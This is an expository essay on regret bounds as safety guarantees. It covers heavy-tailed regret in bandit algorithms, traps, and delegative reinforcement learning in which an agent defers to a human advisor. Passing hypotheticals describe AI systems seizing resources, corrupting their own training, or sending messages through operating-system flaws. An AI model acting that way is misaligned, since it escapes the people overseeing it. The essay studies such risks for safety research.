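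### From an average to a worst case

A low average can hide a high regret under an unlikely hypothesis, as it did with the levers. The bound still limits how high that regret can be. Regret against an optimal agent is never negative, so no hypothesis can offset the regret of another, and each term in the sum is at most the total:

w(h) × Regret(h) ≤ Bayesian regret.

Dividing by the prior probability gives

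Regret(h) ≤ Bayesian regret / w(h).

Osband and colleagues use this step to show that posterior sampling also learns in a fixed environment, or a family of environments, if the prior gives it nonzero probability. Kosoy applies the step to N equally likely hypotheses and gets a worst-case bound N times the Bayesian one. If the true hypothesis has zero prior probability, the step would require dividing by zero, so it gives no bound.

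The factor cannot be improved in general. The agent that never pulled lever B had a Bayesian regret of 0.45, and dividing by 1/1000 gives 450, exactly its regret under "rich". For posterior sampling, the same division gives 593, about twice its actual regret of 297.

A low prior weakens the guarantee much more for an agent than for a forecaster. A prior of 1/1000 adds at most 6.9 nats to a forecaster's total log loss, but it multiplies the bound on an agent's regret by 1,000. Suppose Bayesian regret is √T. After a million rounds it is 1,000, an average of 0.001 per round. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000, the worst-case bound after a million rounds is a million, which is no better than losing everything in every round. Bringing the worst-case average down to 0.001 takes a trillion rounds. A forecaster has to give every hypothesis some weight in every round, and the evidence quickly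 shifts weight toward the true one, but an agent can put off testing an unlikely hypothesis for as long as the test seems to sacrifice too much reward.

A different algorithm can avoid dividing by the prior. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) presents an algorithm inspired by posterior sampling, with a near-optimal regret bound that holds for the worst environment rather than on average over environments. It doesn't need episodes, but the environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

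## How a bound on a harm score becomes a safety guarantee

A regret bound's value for safety depends on what the score measures. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes illustrates this with an example he calls stupid and unrealistic. If an AI system's objective is "don't kill anyone", a proof that it will score well is also a proof that it will not kill many people.

The example follows the order in which Kosoy works. She starts from a precise statement of a property that would make a system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably have it. Many other safety researchers start from a kind of algorithm that might lead to very capable AI, such as deep neural networks, and look for ways to make it safe. Byrnes thinks both approaches could reach the same result, since anyone who proves something good about an existing algorithm can declare afterward that this was the property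 they wanted. But Kosoy's proofs are about performance, and she considers research on such proofs just as relevant to making AI more capable. The mathematics is the same whether a loss of 1 stands for an ignored advertisement or a death, so something outside the theorem has to make it a safety guarantee.

### The inference and its premises

If the losses record harm, a regret bound limits the learner's expected harm minus the competitor's. Adding the competitor's harm to both sides gives

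learner's expected harm ≤ competitor's expected harm + regret bound.

For example, if the clinic's doctor would have 200 treatment failures, and a theorem limits the algorithm's regret against the doctor to 20, then the algorithm will have at most 220 failures on average. To conclude from such a result that a system is safe, one needs five premises:

1. The score counts the harm. A system that put everyone into a coma would score perfectly on "don't kill anyone".
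2. The competitor does little harm.
3. The assumptions behind the bound hold where people use the system.
4. The bound is small in units of harm.
5. The bound covers everything the system does, including effects outside its intended output, such as messages it sends by exploiting a flaw in the operating system.

The two terms on the right side of the inequality are the competitor's harm and the regret bound, so a reader can check them partly by arithmetic.

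### A competitor that does little harm

A learner with zero regret still does as much harm as its competitor, and may do so for much longer. Suppose the competitor is the learner's mentor, a doctor, and each of her decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a career of 100,000 decisions, she has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one. A program that matches her exactly but makes a million decisions has a 63 percent chance. Software can make far more decisions than the person it learned from, so matching a mentor who is safe enough over a working life may not make the learner safe enough over its whole run.

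It is also hard to show from records that a mentor is this safe. Suppose the doctor has made 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a record this clean would still occur about 5 percent of the time, so at the usual 95 percent confidence we can rule out only higher rates. At 3 in 10,000, we would expect about 300 catastrophes in a million decisions. To show from records alone that the expected number is below 0.01, we would need about 300 million decisions without a catastrophe.

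A larger policy class may contain a better policy, but it also raises the regret bound. This table shows the sum of the two terms for the clinic with 1,000 patients when it runs Hedge.

| Policies in the class | Failures of the best one | Regret bound | Limit on the learner's expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed treatments | 300 | 19 | 319 |
| Four rules based on age | 150 | 26 | 176 |
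| 2^1,024 rules based on ten facts | 0 at best | 596 | 596 at best |

Even if one of the rules in the last row had no failures, the guarantee would be worse than the one for two fixed treatments, because the learner has too few patients to find that rule.

If one of the available actions is plainly harmless, such as leaving a machine switched off, the system can take that action every time and has nothing to learn about safety. Regret bounds become useful when inaction also does harm, as it can in a hospital, or when nobody knows which action is safest. Showing that the competitor does little harm then requires evidence.

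Evidence about the competitor's harm has to be available before the run. If the theorem evaluates the competitor in the situations the learner reaches, estimating that harm in advance also requires predicting what the learner will do.

### Total harm and average harm

Hedge's regret bound for ten actions was about 107 over 10,000 rounds and 1,073 over a million. These totals hardly matter if a loss of 1 is an email in the wrong folder, but if it is a death, the bound allows about 107 or 1,073 more deaths than the best action would have caused. The longer run is better by the usual standard of average regret, because the bound falls from one extra death per 93 rounds to one per 932, but it allows ten times as many extra deaths in total.

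Shortening the run does not solve the problem. For ten actions, Hedge's bound is already 1.07 after one round, which is more than anyone can lose in a round, so it never rules out a death. If the designer knows that at least one action does no harm, even without knowing which, Freund and Schapire's other bound shrinks to ln N, or about 2.3 for ten actions, however long the run. That is far below 1,073, but it still does not rule out deaths.

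To make even one death unlikely, the expected number of deaths must be well below 1. Let X be the number of deaths in a run. Since X is either 0 or at least 1, its average cannot be smaller than the probability that it is at least 1:

P(X ≥ 1) ≤ E[X].

By Markov's inequality, if the competitor's expected deaths and the regret bound add up to 0.01, the chance of any death is at most 1 percent. Byrnes also mentions a regret of at most 0.01 as the kind of result that could prove an imperfect system safe. But whether 0.01 is safe depends on the unit of harm. If 1 stands for the death of everyone, an expected harm of 0.01 could mean a 1 percent chance that everyone dies.

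A subconstant bound eventually falls below 0.01, and Plaut and colleagues achieve one with a mentor's help. They contrast it with an earlier bandit result by Barman and colleagues, which is much weaker when applied to catastrophes because it only guarantees that the average chance of catastrophe per round goes to zero. Suppose that chance is 1/√T in each of T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it is 1 percent per round, and the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Over a million rounds, the chance per round falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe is even smaller.

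### When an average is enough

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes settings where good average performance suffices. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The system's behavior then matters only over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, they can correct it before anything irreversible happens. This is plausibly true of a spam filter, but not of an AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

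Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from the result of a decision. The goal is that over T decisions, the system falls short of an aligned system, one that does what people want of it, by at most a constant times

ρk√T.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, ignoring the constant, the limit on the total cost is $1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. If one decision can cost $1 million, the limit becomes $100 billion. The bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

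The harm of a decision here includes all its later consequences, such as those of steering into a bad position. Christiano measures it by asking how well things would go if the system made this decision and an aligned system made all the later ones. We can get from a run in which an aligned system makes every decision to the real run by letting the real system make the first decision, then the first two, and so on. Each step changes the expected outcome by the harm of one decision, so the harms add up to the system's whole shortfall against a competitor that was aligned from the start and followed its own path. But if a decision can destroy everything at stake, ρ is equally large, and the bound guarantees nothing.

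Christiano expects stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to come close to such a bound. The proof requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so his argument for them is informal.

A system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. AI systems could still gradually ruin that world if people did not understand what each piece was for. A bound on average harm would help only if those pieces were scored as harmful.

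### Average runs and unlucky runs

Most of the bounds above limit expected regret, and a single run can turn out much worse than the average. If the expected number of harms is well below 1, Markov's inequality implies that harm in a single run is unlikely. If the expected number is 107, the inequality implies only that the chance of 1,070 or more harms is at most 10 percent.

A Bayesian regret bound also averages over hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1000, a Bayesian regret of 0.01 deaths allows 10 expected extra deaths in the world the learner is in.

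A high-probability bound is a limit that the regret of a single run exceeds with probability at most δ. In each round, the loss of the action Hedge draws differs randomly from the expected loss. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's lemma to whole sequences, shows that these differences add up to more than √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 1 percent, this is about 152. Adding it to the bound of 107 on expected regret shows that Hedge's regret is at most 259 in at least 99 percent of runs. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the limit only to about 370, because δ enters through a logarithm.

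Under bandit feedback, early luck affects which data the learner collects later, so an unlucky start can do lasting damage. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) describes the standard way to get a high-probability bound. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each action's average reward, wide enough that all the ranges are correct with probability 1 − δ, and the proof considers only the runs in which they are. For UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that always plays the action whose range reaches highest, regret is then at most of order √(NT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. But δ must be chosen before the run begins, and if a hospital sets it to 1 percent, the theorem does not limit regret in the worst 1 percent of runs.

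### Why low expected regret can mean heavy tails

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied those worst runs for bandit problems in which each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In such problems, the expected regret of any algorithm that performs reasonably across the whole class of problems must grow at least in proportion to ln T. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if it achieves the slowest possible growth, including the constant. Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, is one such algorithm, and KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, is another. They prove that for many continuous reward distributions, including the Gaussian, every optimized algorithm has

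P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x between a fixed power of T, which may be small, and some fraction of T. The approximation concerns logarithms, so the true probability may differ by a constant or by a factor such as ln T.

Taken at face value, the formula means that about one run in 1,000 has a regret above 1,000. A company with 1,000 copies of the system, each learning separately, should expect one such run. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are this common. If expected regret is of order ln T, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a regret proportional to T to at most order ln T / T. Optimized algorithms come close to this limit, so their tails can hardly be heavier.

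This matters more if a harm twice as large is more than twice as bad, for instance because one large disaster overwhelms hospitals that could have coped with many small accidents. Scoring the square of regret is one way to express this. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and its square about 190, but Fan and Glynn show that the expected square of regret grows roughly as fast as T itself.

The cause is bad luck with the best action. If its first results are poor, an optimized algorithm concludes that it is inferior and rarely tries it again, perhaps c ln T times in the whole run for some constant c. That many unlucky results are enough to hide the mistake until the end. If each has probability q, the chance of all of them is

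q^(c ln T) = T^(−c ln(1/q)),

which falls only as a power of T. Making the run 100 times longer requires only about 4.6c more unlucky results. The opposite mistake, overrating a bad action, is much less likely to last. The algorithm keeps playing that action, so the number of lucky results needed to sustain the mistake is proportional to T.

Fan and Glynn also show that in runs with high regret, the algorithm's estimates for the inferior actions are almost always accurate. A supervisor who checked the results of the treatment in use would find nothing unusual, because the wrong estimate is for a treatment the algorithm has nearly stopped using.

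Harm scores often have only two values, harm or no harm. The tails of the regret distribution are then thinner, but the chance that regret exceeds x still falls only as a power of x. If the best action avoids harm 80 percent of the time and the next best 68 percent, that chance falls as 1/x^1.41 under KL-UCB. If the next best avoids harm 76 percent of the time, the exponent is 1.13. These exponents assume independent results. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best action still avoids harm 80 percent of the time, but its successes and failures come in streaks. The exponents then drop to 0.61 and 0.49, and expected regret grows as a power of T.

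*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to a much wider range of reward distributions, motivated partly by clinical trials. When rewards come from a known finite list of values, it gives the exact exponent of the regret tail for one optimal algorithm. For arbitrary rewards between two fixed limits, which would describe most harm scores, it proves that the algorithm's tail is no heavier than about 1/x. It is still unknown how much thinner the tail might be.

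### The price of thinner tails

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to multiply the amount of exploration in KL-UCB by 1 + b. This raises expected regret by about the same factor in the long run, and the tail then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, expected regret doubles, while the chance of regret above 1,000 drops from about one in 1,000 to about one in a million. The extra exploration also helps if the designer has underestimated how much the rewards vary. If the variance of Gaussian rewards is twice the assumed value, the original algorithm's tail falls no faster than about 1/√x, and its expected regret grows roughly as √T or faster, whereas with b = 1 expected regret stays logarithmic.

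Much thinner tails require giving up logarithmic expected regret. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has logarithmic expected regret, its chance of regret proportional to T falls no faster than some power of T. They also construct an algorithm that explores more than standard algorithms early in the run and less near the end. Its worst-case expected regret is about √T, and its chance of regret above x is at most roughly exp(−cx/√(NT)) for some constant c, so that chance falls exponentially as x grows.

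Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu later worked out the intermediate cases in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), where they compare minimizing expected regret alone to choosing investments only by their expected return. If expected regret on any given problem may grow as T^β over T rounds, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x is about exp(−T^β) for an algorithm that knows T in advance and about exp(−x^β) for one that does not, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With β = 1/2, a million rounds and x = 10,000, these are exp(−1,000) and exp(−100). *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for an algorithm that learns in episodes, where adjusting one parameter makes large regrets less likely but raises expected regret.

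These bandit algorithms rely on some knowledge of the rewards, such as the range that contains their averages. EL-F, the algorithm in Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal's *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026), needs no such knowledge, as long as the rewards are not heavy-tailed. It plays the least-tried action whenever that action has had fewer than g(t) trials by round t, where g(t) grows at least slightly faster than ln t. A good action whose early rewards were low therefore keeps being tried. Expected regret over T rounds is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps between each action's average reward and the best one's, plus a constant. The probability that regret exceeds x eventually falls faster than any power of 1/x.

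This advantage can take a very long run to appear. Suppose there are two actions with Gaussian rewards, a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a formula that Gupta and colleagues derive for such cases, EL-F has a chance of about exp(−0.02 g(T)) of incurring regret proportional to T. With g(t) = (ln t)² and a million rounds, this is about 2 percent, compared with about one in a million for an optimized algorithm that knows the standard deviation. If both formulas held exactly, EL-F with this g would have the lower chance only in runs of more than e^50 rounds, or about 5 × 10²¹. A larger g would make the advantage appear sooner but would raise expected regret.

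More exploration makes these tails thinner because the learner retries actions that have looked bad so far, but some of those actions really are bad. In the million-round example, EL-F tries the worse action about 190 times or more. This is reasonable if each trial does little harm, but if a single trial can kill someone, the added exploration is itself dangerous.

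## Irreversible mistakes and handing decisions to an advisor

Extra exploration helps a learner only if it can recover from the mistakes it makes while exploring. Kosoy defines a trap as a state after which regret grows at least in proportion to the length of the run, whatever the learner does. Kosoy uses two small environments to prove that, when traps are possible, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without outside knowledge.

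### Two mirror-image environments

In the first environment, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action b gives no reward and moves the agent to a state where it can never get any reward again. The second environment is the same, except that a and b are swapped. In both, the best policy gets a total reward of T over T rounds.

Let p be the probability that an algorithm picks a in the first round. This probability is the same in both environments, because the algorithm has not observed anything that could distinguish them. In the first environment, the algorithm picks b with probability 1 − p and loses all T rewards, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. In the second, it is at least pT. The two regrets add up to at least T, so one of them is at least T/2. Over 10,000 rounds, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two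 environments.

Adding a third action that does nothing and gives no reward would not help. Waiting reveals nothing about a and b, so the agent's first choice between them is still a guess, and an agent that waits forever also loses T. The problem is hard because the mistake is permanent. If the wrong action lost only one round's reward, the agent could try both and lose 1 in total.

The Heaven or Hell problem of Plaut and colleagues has the same structure. An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it.

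### Resets and recoverable errors

Most regret bounds for environments with states avoid this problem by allowing resets, assuming that the agent can undo any mistake, or measuring regret in a way that ignores earlier damage. An algorithm can then try everything and still have low regret.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming away permanent mistakes is a worse simplification than most. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one designed for a world without permanent mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers left out that kind of failure. Developers could train a system in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, but Plaut and colleagues expect a sufficiently general agent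 to meet unfamiliar situations after it leaves.

A smaller group of researchers studies settings where mistakes can be permanent, but gives the agent enough knowledge to avoid them. In some of this work, the agent knows from the start which actions are forbidden. In other work, it knows one policy that is certain to be safe, but it also gets periodic resets.

### Why exploring agents enter traps

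Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret under the forgiving measures eventually enter every trap they encounter, if their guarantees cover a wide enough range of environments. For example, suppose an agent has five actions, one of which leads to a trap, and it explores by picking an action at random in 1 percent of rounds. Its chance of entering the trap is 0.2 percent per round. Its chance of avoiding the trap is about 14 percent over 1,000 rounds and about 2 in a billion over 10,000.

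Gradually exploring less only delays a fatal mistake. If the agent picks at random with probability 1/t in round t, it has about a 5 percent chance of surviving a million rounds, and this chance goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the agent cuts exploration so sharply that it makes only a finite number of random choices in an endless run, it might survive, but it might also never try the best action.

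Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about agents that cannot rule out any computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the highest achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap satisfies this definition, because no agent could do better from there.

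To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, an agent must keep testing every kind of behavior, since in some environment the behavior it neglects is the one that earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". For example, an autopilot that had lost the ability to crash the plane would presumably also be unable to fly it.

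The theorem assumes that the agent can't secure nearly maximal rewards forever, because otherwise it would have no reason to keep exploring. The theorem does not specify when the agent is destroyed, which might be long after anyone has stopped using the system. It also does not apply to an agent that can rule out most environments from the start. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help.

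### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's 2019 paper also relies on outside help and proves how fast regret falls. She argues that people already know how to avoid most traps in the tasks they perform, but that much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally. An agent could instead acquire it by occasionally letting a person decide.

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each round whether to act itself or delegate to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and the resulting state. The agent knows how much reward each state gives but not which of N hypotheses is true, and it starts by giving them equal probability. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state.

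The algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. At the start of every interval of τ rounds, draw one hypothesis at random, using the current probabilities, and adopt an optimal policy for it.
2. In each round, look up the action this policy recommends. If the advisor would sometimes take that action under every surviving hypothesis, take it.
3. If the advisor would never take it under at least one surviving hypothesis, delegate.
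4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. Permanently discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If step 5 removes the hypothesis the agent is following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes only actions that pass the test in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

In the mirror-image environments, the agent needs to delegate only once if the advisor always takes the good action. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never take the recommended action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice then reveals which environment they are in.

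An agent can also outperform its advisor. Suppose there are three actions: one leads to a trap, one does nothing, and one gives a reward of 1. The advisor never takes the first, takes the second 80 percent of the time, and the third 20 percent. The agent knows these percentages but not which action is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates until the advisor first takes the rewarded action, which happens after five delegations on average. After that, the agent takes that action every time and earns 1 per round, while the advisor alone would average 0.2.

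### What the advisor must do

The proof requires two properties of the advisor, and Kosoy calls an advisor who has both ε-sane:

- In every state, the advisor takes only actions that preserve the best reward achievable in the long run. In particular, the advisor never enters a trap.
- In every state, there is an action that is optimal for long-term planning and that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε.

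The first property makes step 2 a safety test. If the advisor would sometimes take an action under the true hypothesis, that action is safe. So an action that passes the test under every surviving hypothesis is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. Actions that the advisor takes are also safe. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after it has discarded the true hypothesis.

Discarding hypotheses is thus the only dangerous step, but without it the agent could keep delegating because of a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Each time the agent discards a hypothesis, the chance that it is the true one is at most η, and the agent can do this at most N − 1 times. The chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is therefore at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses.

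The second property limits the number of delegations. When the agent delegates an action that its current policy recommends, the advisor would take that action with probability greater than ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so watching the advisor helps the agent tell them apart. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts out lacking ln N nats of information, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

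An ε-sane advisor may be bad at the task. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor who chooses uniformly at random can be ε-sane, as long as ε is less than 1 divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would be safe, but its regret would grow linearly.

### The bounds on regret and delegations

Kosoy's agent plans for an endless run but gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the horizon T. If γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 rounds. Kosoy expresses regret as a fraction of the highest possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1.

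Averaged over the N hypotheses, this fraction is at most an unknown constant C times

ηN + t̄/τ + √(τ ln N / (ηT)) + τ ln N (1/ε + A) / (η²T).

Here A is the number of actions, and t̄ is roughly the number of rounds' worth of full reward that a mistake can lose when it is not permanent, averaged over the hypotheses.

The first term covers the chance of discarding the truth. The second comes from changing policy at the end of each interval, which may leave the agent in an inconvenient state. The third is the cost of following policies for false hypotheses, and the fourth is the cost of delegating. A lower η shrinks the first term but raises the last two. Kosoy balances all four by letting η shrink as T^(−1/4) and τ grow as T^(1/4). Multiplying by N turns the average into a bound for each hypothesis, as in any step from Bayesian to worst-case regret, and the result is

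regret ≤ C × [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1) / T]^(1/4).

Total regret therefore grows at most as T^(3/4), which is sublinear. The probability of more than K delegations is at most the same expression plus

(C/K) × [N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + A)³ T]^(1/4),

so the typical number of delegations grows only as T^(1/4). Both results require a sufficiently long horizon, and the designer has to choose it in advance because η and τ depend on it.

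Plaut and colleagues know of only one other paper, by Maillard and co-authors (2019), that uses outside help to bound regret on reward when mistakes can be permanent. That bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be and grows linearly in the worst case.

### How long the horizon has to be

Suppose there are N = 10 hypotheses and A = 5 actions, with ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9. The expression in square brackets is then

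10⁶ × 2.303 × 15 × 10 / T, or about 3.45 × 10⁸ / T.

If C is 1, the bound on regret falls below 1 percent of the maximum once the fourth root of this number is below 0.01. That requires a horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ rounds, or about 1.1 billion years at one decision per second. For horizons shorter than about 345 million rounds, the bound is above 1, so it does not rule out the agent losing everything.

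| Change to the example | Horizon needed for the bound |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 hypotheses instead of 10 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Regret below 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |

Over the original horizon, the chance of more than K delegations is at most 0.01 + 6.1 million / K. So with at least 98 percent probability, the agent delegates no more than about 610 million times, or an average of once every 56 million rounds.

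These figures are upper limits, and the proof gives no reason to think an agent needs that long. One of the examples above took one delegation, and the other took five on average. The theorem shows that an agent can learn to act well among traps with only occasional help, but not how quickly a real system would do so.

The horizon is so long mostly because of the demand for high reward. In the example, Kosoy's formula sets η to about 0.0001, so the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most 0.09 percent averaged over the hypotheses, and at most 0.9 percent for any one of them. This limit on the chance of entering a trap is the same for a run of any length, even an endless one.

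For the same η, the explicit version of the delegation bound gives an expected number of delegations of at most about 606,000, provided the agent doesn't discard the true hypothesis. A much shorter run might therefore consist almost entirely of delegations, and the agent would be safe because the advisor was choosing the actions. Lowering η to one in a million would reduce the limit on the chance of a trap by a factor of 100, but could require up to 100 times as many delegations.

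### An advisor who sometimes errs

Kosoy first studied delegation in a setting where the advisor could enter a trap by mistake. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent doesn't know the environment or the reward and has to learn both with help from an advisor who knows them. The advisor may be a soft-maximizer, which takes better actions more often but takes every action with some positive probability.

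Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, objected in the comments that such an advisor must have a positive chance of entering a trap, because a trap is a loss of limited size, which a soft-maximizer will sometimes choose. The agent relies on the advisor to avoid traps, so it would also have a positive chance of entering one, which makes its regret linear. Everitt could not see how this agent could be sure of getting most of the available reward.

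Kosoy replied that the argument is right for a fixed policy as the horizon T grows. If the policy has a chance p of entering a trap, its regret is at least of order pT. But her theorem concerns a family of policies, with a different agent and advisor for each horizon. The advisor becomes more careful as the horizon grows, so p shrinks toward zero and pT can grow more slowly than T.

She shows how careful the advisor must be using the same three actions as before: a trap, an idle action and one that gives a reward of 1. The probability that the advisor chooses the trap has to shrink faster than exp(−T^(2/3)), and the rewarding action has to be more likely than the idle one by a factor of slightly more than exp(T^(−1/3)). At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, these two expressions are about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 1.11. At a million rounds, they are exp(−10,000) and about 1.01. The advisor therefore has to avoid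 the trap almost perfectly, but its choice between the other two actions can be little better than a coin toss.

The exponent 2/3 arises because the agent in the proof delegates on the order of T^(2/3) times. A soft-maximizer's expected loss per decision, as a fraction of everything at stake, is at most about 1/β, where β measures how strongly it favors better actions. The total loss from delegating is therefore at most about T^(2/3)/β, and this bound vanishes only if β grows faster than T^(2/3).

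Everitt also asked why the agent would not always let the advisor decide. Kosoy answered that in the three-action example, the advisor is guaranteed only slightly more than half of the available reward, while the agent's share approaches all of it. Because no loss is infinite, the agent may also accept a small chance of entering a trap, provided this chance goes to zero as the horizon grows.

The reply answers the mathematical objection, but it requires the advisor to become exponentially more careful as the machine runs for longer, and people don't do that. An advisor who enters a trap once in a million decisions has a 45 percent chance of doing so at least once in 606,000 delegations.

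An error rate like this would also make the safety test in the 2019 algorithm fail. The test checks only whether the advisor would ever take an action, so an action that leads to a trap would pass if the advisor took it once in a million times under every surviving hypothesis. The agent might then take that action without delegating.

### Comparing the two assumptions

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced an early form of the conditions that the 2019 paper uses. Kosoy called these early conditions much weaker than those of the inverse version. They are weaker for ordinary choices but stricter for traps.

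| | Inverse version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the reward | No | Yes |
| Environments | General | Finite Markov decision processes |
| Advisor and traps | May enter one, with a probability that shrinks rapidly as T grows | Never enters one |
| Advisor's ordinary choices | The best action must be the most likely one | An optimal action must have a probability above ε |
| Growth of total regret | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |

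Over a trillion rounds, the two growth rates give 10⁸ and 10⁹, ignoring constants. The inverse version also has a variant for advisors who are uncertain about the environment. If the agent correctly assumes that the advisor's beliefs are well calibrated, its performance approaches the best that anyone could do with those beliefs. It cannot do better in general, because an advisor who doesn't know which of the mirror-image environments is real cannot teach the agent which one it is.

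The 2019 conditions also have to hold in every state, including states the agent brought about on its own. For example, a surgeon might be a safe advisor for operations she would have started herself, but still make a fatal mistake when a machine hands her a half-finished operation she would never have attempted.

The advisor may become untrustworthy for other reasons, such as someone tampering with the channel that carries the advice. Kosoy calls such states corrupt and has the agent treat them as traps. MIRI, the research institute that supported the work, explains in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that under certain assumptions the agent will then never enter a state where its reward or advice has been tampered with. One assumption is that the advisor never causes corruption while it is still reliable.

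Kosoy acknowledged in 2017 that these conditions are unrealistic for people, and that they make the theory unsuitable for preventing catastrophes that people can't prevent alone. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of striking each day until someone stops it. Every day of delay then permanently lowers the best outcome anyone can expect. An advisor who doesn't immediately take the best countermeasure therefore violates the first condition, even though no single action looks like walking into a trap.

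*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a follow-up that Kosoy posted later that year, divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending. The advisor must meet the original conditions only in the safe states, and may lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones. The regret bound then also depends on how quickly value falls in the dangerous states, which is essentially the rate of catastrophes, and on how long an optimal policy would take to reach safety.

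## Driving the total chance of catastrophe to zero

Kosoy's agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis on its list, which becomes unworkable when the environment is complex and the list is long. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., ICML 2025) instead uses an agent that has no hypotheses about how the environment works. This agent acts alone only when its situation resembles an earlier one in which the mentor showed it what to do. Their goal is for the total extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run to go to zero as the horizon grows.

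### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round, the agent observes an input, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor, who shows which action it would take, and the agent takes that action. The payoff is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all the rounds gives the agent's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. This is exact even if the risks in different rounds are connected, because each payoff is conditional on having survived so far.

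Write xₜ for the input in round t, yₜ for the agent's action, m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μₜ(x, y) for the payoff of action y on input x. The regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where both products run over the rounds t = 1, …, T. Suppose the mentor's actions carry no risk, and over 1,000 rounds the agent departs from them ten times, each time with a payoff of 0.99. The agent's chance of survival is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and its regret is 0.096.

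The total chance of catastrophe includes the mentor's own risk as well as the regret, so Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

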